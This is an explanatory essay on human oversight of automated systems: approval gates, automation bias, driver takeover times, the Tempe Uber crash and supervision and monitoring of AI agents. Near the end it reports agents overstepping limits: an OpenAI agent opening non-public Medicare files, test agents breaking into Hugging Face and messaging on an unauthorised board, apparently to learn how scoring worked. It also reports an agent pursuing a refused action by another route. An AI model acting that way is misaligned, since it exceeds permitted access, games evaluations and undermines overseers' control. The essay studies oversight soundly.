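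A clerk who can intervene before a decision takes effect is on the loop, whether the window is 30 days or 30 seconds. A car's emergency braking, however, happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. Someone who sets the braking thresholds beforehand, and can revise them after seeing how the car behaves, has what Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" control. They count this as on the loop, whereas on the grid it belongs to programming. Even with the repaired terms, a person's classification depends on the process, so the same driver may be in the loop for lane changes, if the car asks her to confirm them, and on the loop for the choice of route.

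### Problems that the repair leaves

Baum and Laux's definitions give one answer about the clerk, where the older ones gave several. But if only some people adopt them, they will add another meaning to those already in use. Anderson and Fort found little open disagreement about the terms, because writers tended to coin new ones for new contexts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* had already proposed another way of sorting the set-ups in 2025.

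The objection about power still largely holds. A clerk who approves 400 invoices a day without reading them is still in the loop, because no payment goes out without her. Baum and Laux accept this and treat oversight as a separate matter. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor and intervene to substantially reduce the risks. An overseer is on the loop by definition, and may protect people better than someone who approves everything. One person can do both jobs, but then she is checking a process she takes part in, so Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent, higher-level reviewer.

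They admit that it is hard to say how much risk reduction counts as substantial. A company can therefore be humanwashing even when it correctly describes its clerk as in the loop. The causal definition may even make her a better crumple zone, because under it every bad payment needed her approval, whether or not she could have recognised that it was bad.

The objection about dimensions is stronger, because Baum and Laux add a second dimension, which is whether a person could reach the same judgement without the machine. A judge can weigh a risk score against her own reading of the case. But an intensive-care doctor who has worked with a warning system for years may have learned to detect danger the way the software does. Although she has the authority to override it, she may miss the same patients it misses.

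Baum and Laux's definitions do not specify which of Crootof and colleagues' nine roles a person is supposed to fill. They also apply only to systems in operation, so they do not cover the radiologists who labelled the scans before the hospital bought the detector. Machine-learning engineers can still call those radiologists humans in the loop, and a hospital that follows Baum and Laux's definition will believe that a doctor has to approve each result.

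## Piloting: does a person's approval improve the outcome?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful, and a reviewer has to approve each action before it takes effect. She blocks 70% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Her average day looks like this:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| She blocks | 1.4 | 10 |
| She approves | 0.6 | 988 |

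About one in eight of the actions she blocks is harmful. At 20 seconds per action, the review takes her over five hours, and about three harmful actions still get through in a five-day week.

By accuracy alone, she makes things worse. The agent by itself does the right thing 998 times out of 1,000. With her approval the figure falls to about 989, because she stops far more good actions than bad ones. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that are harmless, c the share of harmful actions she blocks, and s the share of harmless actions she blocks. She improves accuracy only if

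(1 − a)c > as

In this example the left side is 0.0014 and the right side is about 0.01.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though, and companies install approval gates because some mistakes are much worse than others. Leaving her wages aside, this gate is worth having if a harmful action does more than about seven times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. Losing a customer database easily exceeds that. With a better agent, the required ratio is higher. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and she is as careful as before, it rises from 7 to about 140.

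The argument from judgement depends on these percentages more than the other arguments for approving each consequential act do. The arguments from dignity and accountability don't depend on how many errors an approver catches, but they too hold only if she pays attention. Most of the measurements come from medicine and software, so they apply to weapons only by analogy.

### People and AI together

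*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This resembles an approval gate, except that the person chose an answer instead of only accepting or refusing one.

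The three researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team used the same interface for two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone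 and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than a machine at a task are also worse at recognising when it is wrong.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In three experiments, the designers divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand. These combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the experiments produced only four results, so the difference could easily be chance.

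The results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now several years old. The review also doesn't show whether requiring a person's approval prevents disasters, because average accuracy can fall while the worst mistakes become rarer, as happens with the reviewer.

Later trials with language models show a similar pattern. In 2024, researchers gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could consult a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two further trials. In 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026, physicians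 improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

These trials don't yet justify removing the physician. A written case is someone else's description of the patient, and a physician who examines the patient may notice something the description leaves out.

### When the machine is wrong

An approver is needed mainly when the machine is wrong, which is also when automation bias does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this bias in aviation and monitoring, where people act on a system's incorrect advice and overlook problems it fails to flag.

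*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product that made so many mistakes would probably lose its users' trust, so the effect in a clinic may well be smaller.

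In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 right ones.

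Citations made physicians much less likely to resist bad advice. When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would therefore have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting every AI answer.

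Other experiments found less damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, but 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

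*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. Such a low rate can make reviewers seem reliable simply because they were rarely tested, since the model made only 120 wrong predictions. The researchers attributed 12 of the 32 declines strictly to a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction, or one for every ten the model made.

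*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical practice that found no sign of automation bias. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who worked without it, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

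*Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from the French data protection authority, describes a laboratory experiment modelled on COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They could not judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and their biases amplified those of the algorithm.

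People can also reject good advice. In forecasting experiments that Barot reviews, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human predictions, even though these were wrong up to twice as often. An approver who distrusted a machine in this way would block harmless actions more often.

### What users of coding agents approve

Users of coding agents may answer dozens of approval requests a day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified 15 production systems that ask for approval while an agent runs, most of them before every command or call. The AI company Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

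A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer in the opening example would approve 99.8% of actions. A better test of carelessness is to plant a few requests that users ought to refuse, like false invoices among a clerk's real ones.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's commands, blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

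At a catch rate of 13.6%, the reviewer in the opening example would stop about one harmful action every four days, instead of five or six in the same period. She would add even less if she were backing up an automatic check. The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

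Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own work. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But people who choose manual approval may do different work, and an AI model graded the harm. In an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the automatic check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

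People did much better in a short test that used plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, taking about eight seconds per action.

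More than a third of the actions were overreach, so Yan's participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a user whose agent does harm twice in 1,000 actions. The score also depends on what counts as overreach. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many people would welcome it.

For another group, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participants. The 10 included all seven overreaching actions, and the participants approved 46% of those seven. If the model had blocked all 10, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the task required.

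### How approval changes with experience

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people's use of Claude Code changes as they become familiar with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

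Many users therefore seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop when piloting. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may just be attempting harder tasks. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, frozen or doing too much. These categories don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

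Automatic approval looks worse in records of failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request had contained too little information, so some reports involve both problems. Since all the reports are about trouble, they don't show how often automatic approval works well. They do suggest that the two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of uninformative requests have a reason to turn them off.

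### When approval helps

The best-supported condition is that the person is better than the machine at the task. As models improve, fewer tasks will meet it. But a user may know things that a model could not work out from general ability alone, such as which files a colleague still needs.

This may explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users know what they want better than the agent does, but they may not know what a long command will do. Permission requests also come up more often than plans, so fatigue could explain part of the difference.

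If fatigue is the problem, fewer requests should help. Suppose a filter refers 50 of the 1,000 daily actions to the reviewer, including 90% of the harmful ones, and she spends two minutes on each. If the extra time raises her catch rate to 80%, she stops 1.44 harmful actions a day, about as many as before, and spends an hour and forty minutes reviewing. Three out of four of the actions she blocks are now harmful. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a filter of this kind. It works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks for approval only when an operation would cross the boundary.

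The evidence for this remedy is mixed. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% supports it. But in Yan's study, participants who received 10 requests blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who received 18. Neither 10 nor 18 requests is enough to wear anyone out, so fewer requests may help only people who would otherwise receive dozens.

Irreversible actions are an obvious choice for referral to a person. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who spent five minutes on each irreversible action would need 40 minutes for every 1,000 actions. However, an AI model classified the actions, and a reversible action can still do harm before somebody reverses it.

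Cheng and Cheng propose asking a person for approval only when risk, uncertainty or a policy requires it, and suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a decision can safely be automated. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that treated it as evidence of safety could stop asking for approval when people were simply approving requests without reading them.

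Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. In an experiment Barot describes, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Bad advice led to worse diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that the physicians may have been influenced because they had no chance to form their own opinion first, rather than because they deferred to AI.

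Deciding first is only a partial remedy. The dermatology physicians had already committed to an answer, yet they still gave up correct ones when a citation seemed to support the AI. The AI had selected those citations, so they were not an independent check. A coding agent's approval request can be just as unhelpful, since a user who approves "python3 setup.py" lets a script run without seeing what is in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action. Requests could also list the files the action would change.

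Refusing a request doesn't always prevent the result. One practitioner interviewed for the same study refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. A reviewer who blocks 70% of harmful actions may therefore prevent less than 70% of the harm.

### A study that would settle the matter

None of these experiments measures how much approving an agent's actions improves a person's own work over months, when harmful actions are rare. An organisation that doesn't sell agents should test this by randomly assigning developers to use an agent with one of four arrangements: no check, an automatic check, developer approval of every action, or an automatic check that refers a few consequential actions to the developer along with independent information about their effects.

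The researchers would plant requests that look dangerous but cannot do any damage, about as often as real dangerous requests occur. They would count the harm that approval failed to prevent, including harm done by another route, and weigh it against the harmless actions blocked and the time spent on reviews.

The study would need about 290 harmful actions in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level. If each reviewer sees two a day, that would take one reviewer 145 working days, or 29 reviewers a five-day week. But a week is too short for habits to form, and decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the study would need more people and several months. It should also record how each reviewer's catch rate changes with the number of requests she has already answered, to show how many a person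 can handle in a day before approval becomes routine.

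## Supervision: can a watching person intervene in time?

A supervisor who doesn't approve a machine's actions beforehand has to catch its mistakes as they happen. She must notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and carry the response out. She can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time left before harm

Suppose a car is driving itself at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead, and its software has failed to detect the obstacle. The car will get there in 5 seconds. The supervisor behind the wheel has less time than that, because the car needs room to stop. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in 28.6 metres. With distance d, speed v and deceleration a, she has to start braking within

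d/v − v/2a = 100/20 − 20/14 ≈ 3.6 seconds

If the driver takes half a second to see the obstacle, a second to realise that the car isn't going to stop and half a second to press the brake, the car stops with 31 metres to spare. If she first spends two seconds reading a message, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres a second. If she reads for three seconds, it hits at full speed. At 30 metres a second, the car reaches the obstacle sooner and needs more room to stop, so she has only 1.2 seconds to start braking.

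Unlike a driver, a supervisor also needs to know whether the machine is about to deal with the obstacle itself. Suppose this car normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It would start braking 67 metres from an obstacle it had detected, so for the first 1.7 seconds it behaves the same way whether or not it has detected the obstacle. If she waits to find out, she has 1.9 seconds left. If the car normally brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it starts 40 metres away, and waiting leaves her 0.6 seconds. She could brake whenever she is in doubt, but then she would be doing much of the driving. A display of the objects the car has detected would help, provided she looks at it.

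### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to lengthen all three of the supervisor's times. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

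Problems are harder to notice when so little happens, and Bainbridge, like Cummings, says people can watch effectively for only about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some plants make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

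The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank springs a slow leak, a controller that keeps the water level steady will let in more water. The level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to control.

A supervisor takes longer to understand what is happening because they have not been following the process closely. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in a hurry cannot prepare this way and must act on very little information.

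Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. She may overcorrect, and then not know whether the plant has a fault or she misjudged her last adjustment. She is also likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that when a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people, the operators can't check each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The objection is weaker where people can recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. For example, a passenger who can't drive may still see that the car is heading for a wall.

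She suggests that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. For failures that become dangerous within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the plant.

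A plant that rarely needs its operators may need to spend the most on training them, since they get almost no practice at work. Few companies would want to spend that money on people who seem to have nothing to do.

### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

People who have been supervising a machine are worse at taking over its task than people who have been doing the task all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defines as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

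Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the explanation in 1995 with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, did varying amounts of the work, from none to all. When it failed, the participants had to make the decisions themselves, and those with lower situation awareness took longer. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness partly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

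In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage or took over a later one. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did, then measured how far the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

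| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the degree of automation correlated negatively with both recovery after the failure and situation awareness (tau = −0.84 for each).

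Onnasch and her colleagues found the largest trade-off when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever recovery matters. This is plausible, but the −0.90 comes from only the two experiments that measured recovery.

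The individual results also disagree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, 30 people worked at various levels of automation and experienced several failures. This time more automation went with better situation awareness (+0.60) and higher workload (+0.80), but had almost no relation to recovery (+0.03). Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no relation and two found that it rose.

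Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, accept that Onnasch and her colleagues had reasonable criteria for choosing experiments. But they doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather derive design principles from evidence about complex work. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students working in simulations, which is a fair reason for caution about applying the results to a control room with an experienced crew. The rankings also omit the size of each effect, so they show that supervisors tend to recover less well, but not whether recovery takes them a second longer or a minute longer.

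### How long drivers take

Studies of automated cars measure how many seconds drivers need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over or a critical event occurred, such as a vehicle braking ahead. Takeover time ran from that moment until the driver first steered, braked or pressed a button.

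The studies yielded 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took the longest when the car gave them a 60-second countdown, so a long takeover doesn't necessarily mean the driver couldn't have reacted sooner. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In the most urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds.

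By comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much various circumstances matter:

| Circumstance | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having had one's eyes closed | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at something that doesn't need holding | 0.29 seconds longer |
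| Receiving a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Some of these estimates, including those for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration, come from five or fewer studies. The difference between holding a device and just looking at one suggests that freeing the hands takes much of the extra time. Age made no clear difference. The effect of a second takeover supports Bainbridge's argument for practice, but it also means that drivers may take longer to take over in their first real emergency than the averages suggest.

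The supervisor in the opening example had 3.6 seconds to start braking. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would be fast enough. When drivers held a device, the average was 3.61 seconds, which is slightly too slow.

Averages can make supervision look safer than it is, because the slowest drivers cause the crashes. Suppose takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of human reaction times. About 17% of drivers would then take longer than 3.6 seconds, even though the average driver stops in time. The published averages may also be too low, since they leave out drivers who never reacted.

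Real supervisors may do worse for two more reasons. First, the measured time ends at the driver's first movement, and some studies found that drivers in a hurry braked or steered dangerously hard. Second, in 486 of the 520 measurements, the car asked the driver to take over. Drivers who get such a request have less need to notice the problem themselves, but a car that has misclassified an obstacle may not issue one. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so drivers might have been less careful than on a real road, but also slower.

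Researchers have more recently studied what drivers do before they have to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviews research on cars that steer and adjust their speed but require constant monitoring. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others found that their mental workload was about the same as in manual driving. These results can both be true, since a driver may be just as busy as before but with something other than the road.

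### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands and foot near the controls, and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

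| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Is looking down |
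| 1 | Is still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to turn the wheel |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

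An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact when it came out of a bend and the pedestrian was in plain view. Police found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The formula from the opening example gives the operator about 2.6 seconds to start braking, which is within the NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds. This is only a third of a second longer than the average takeover in the most urgent experiments, so even a watchful operator would have had little time to spare. But slowing the car without stopping it could also have given the pedestrian time to get out of its path.

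The software's design made the operator's attention essential. Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, so she got no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact.

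Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and relied on a person instead. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test of its system by a British research centre, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

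Nobody was effectively supervising the operator either. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It removed the second after giving the first a tablet for the notes. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The operator who was streaming had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had earned an award for her performance. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor, along with the company's neglect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails.

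The operator was supposed to watch for the whole trip, which nominally put her in the loop of supervision, but the car kept going while she looked at her phone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. If such an alert had sounded three seconds into her last glance, she would have had about 1.9 seconds to start braking.

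Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She is only partly an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, since she was watching television by choice, but Uber chose a design that depended on her attention.

### When agents act faster than people read

An agent's supervisor usually reads a log of what the agent has done, and the log can grow faster than she reads. Suppose an agent acts every 5 seconds and she needs 20 seconds to check each action. After an hour, the agent has taken 720 actions and she has checked 180. If it does something harmful half an hour into the job, she will reach that entry an hour and a half later. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to this kind of office work, where agents do the job and a person watches in case something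 goes wrong.

The time left before harm also depends on the kind of harm. When an agent opens a confidential file, the breach happens at once. A supervisor cannot undo it, but she can still stop the agent from opening a second file, and the organisation can try to prevent anyone from misusing the first.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, between one and three months later, and told the Australian government in September. OpenAI could not have intervened before August, however quickly it was able to stop the agent. The government, which was responsible for the files, could not respond until September, so its response time also includes OpenAI's delay in telling it.

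In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and its staff moved to contain them, a week after the attack had ended.

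METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a single message from one to another was enough to show a supervisor that something was wrong. Reading all 70,000 messages and files would have taken one person about 390 hours at 20 seconds each, but nobody needed to read them all. The volume therefore doesn't explain why the problem was missed. An alarm for any communication between agents could have prompted people to look long before there were thousands of messages, provided it reached someone with the authority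 to stop the test.

In both incidents, supervision failed the timing condition at the first step. At Tempe the operator looked up one second before the impact, whereas OpenAI took days in one case and more than a month in the other. A faster stop button would not have made up for either delay. These are only two cases, both public because they went wrong, so they can't show how often OpenAI's supervision catches an agent in time.

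### Models that monitor other models

A second model can read an agent's log as fast as the agent writes it. In a July 2026 account, OpenAI described monitoring sequences of an agent's actions instead of judging each action by itself. This matters when every step looks ordinary. One £40 refund from a customer-service agent isn't unusual, but 50 of them to the same account in an afternoon probably are, and a monitor that checks each refund separately couldn't detect the pattern.

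Evidence from a sequence of actions takes time to build up, though. Suppose the refunds become suspicious only after the tenth, and the agent makes one every five minutes. Even a perfect monitor would not raise the alarm until 45 minutes after the first refund, when the agent had already paid out £400. A lower threshold would limit the loss but flag more customers who are owed several refunds. If a single action can cause harm, the organisation still needs an approval gate or a limit set in advance.

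How much time a monitor saves depends on what happens after its alarm. If the monitor alerts a person while the agent carries on, the time she takes to understand the problem and act still uses up the time left to intervene. If the monitor pauses the agent, she can take as long as she needs, provided that pausing is safe. An agent drafting a report can safely be paused for a weekend, but stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do damage.

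Pausing works best when false alarms are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sequences a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful sequences and 1% of the others. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, only 9 of them justified. Investigating each alarm for five minutes would take 84 hours a day, which is about ten people's work. If the company employs only two people to do it, most of the paused agents will wait a long time, and someone will probably propose letting them resume automatically.

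A monitor that stops or corrects the agent by itself takes people out of the supervision loop, as run-time assurance does in aircraft. But run-time assurance relies on a monitor simple enough for engineers to understand fully, and a language model used as a monitor is too complex for that. Like other monitors, it can miss harmful behaviour and flag harmless behaviour, particularly in situations unlike those its developers tested.

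Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm also applies to a monitoring model. A company can plant harmless test cases and check that the alarms arrive, as a building manager tests a fire alarm. This is a better use of a person's attention than rereading the log, because each test has a known answer and happens when she is ready for it.

### Measuring intervention in time

No study has followed people supervising agents over several months and measured how often they intervene before harm occurs. An independent organisation could run one by randomly assigning supervisors to three groups. The first would read the agent's log themselves, the second would respond to a monitor's alerts while the agent continues, and the third would respond after the monitor has paused the agent. In a fourth group, a monitor could stop the agents without involving anyone.

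The researchers would plant harmless faults, as in the trial of approval gates, but would include some that trigger no alarm. For each fault, they would record when it began, when somebody noticed it, when that person understood it and when the agent stopped. The study should report how many interventions came too late and how much harm would have occurred by then, rather than only averages, for the same reason as with drivers.

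When faults are rare, testing whether supervisors intervene in time takes many hours. To show with 95% confidence that they do so in at least 99% of cases, a test would need about 300 planted faults per group, with no misses. If a supervisor meets one fault in 100 hours, each group would need 30,000 hours of supervision, or 15 people working full time for a year. Planting faults more often would shorten the test, but it would also keep the supervisors more alert than they would be at work.

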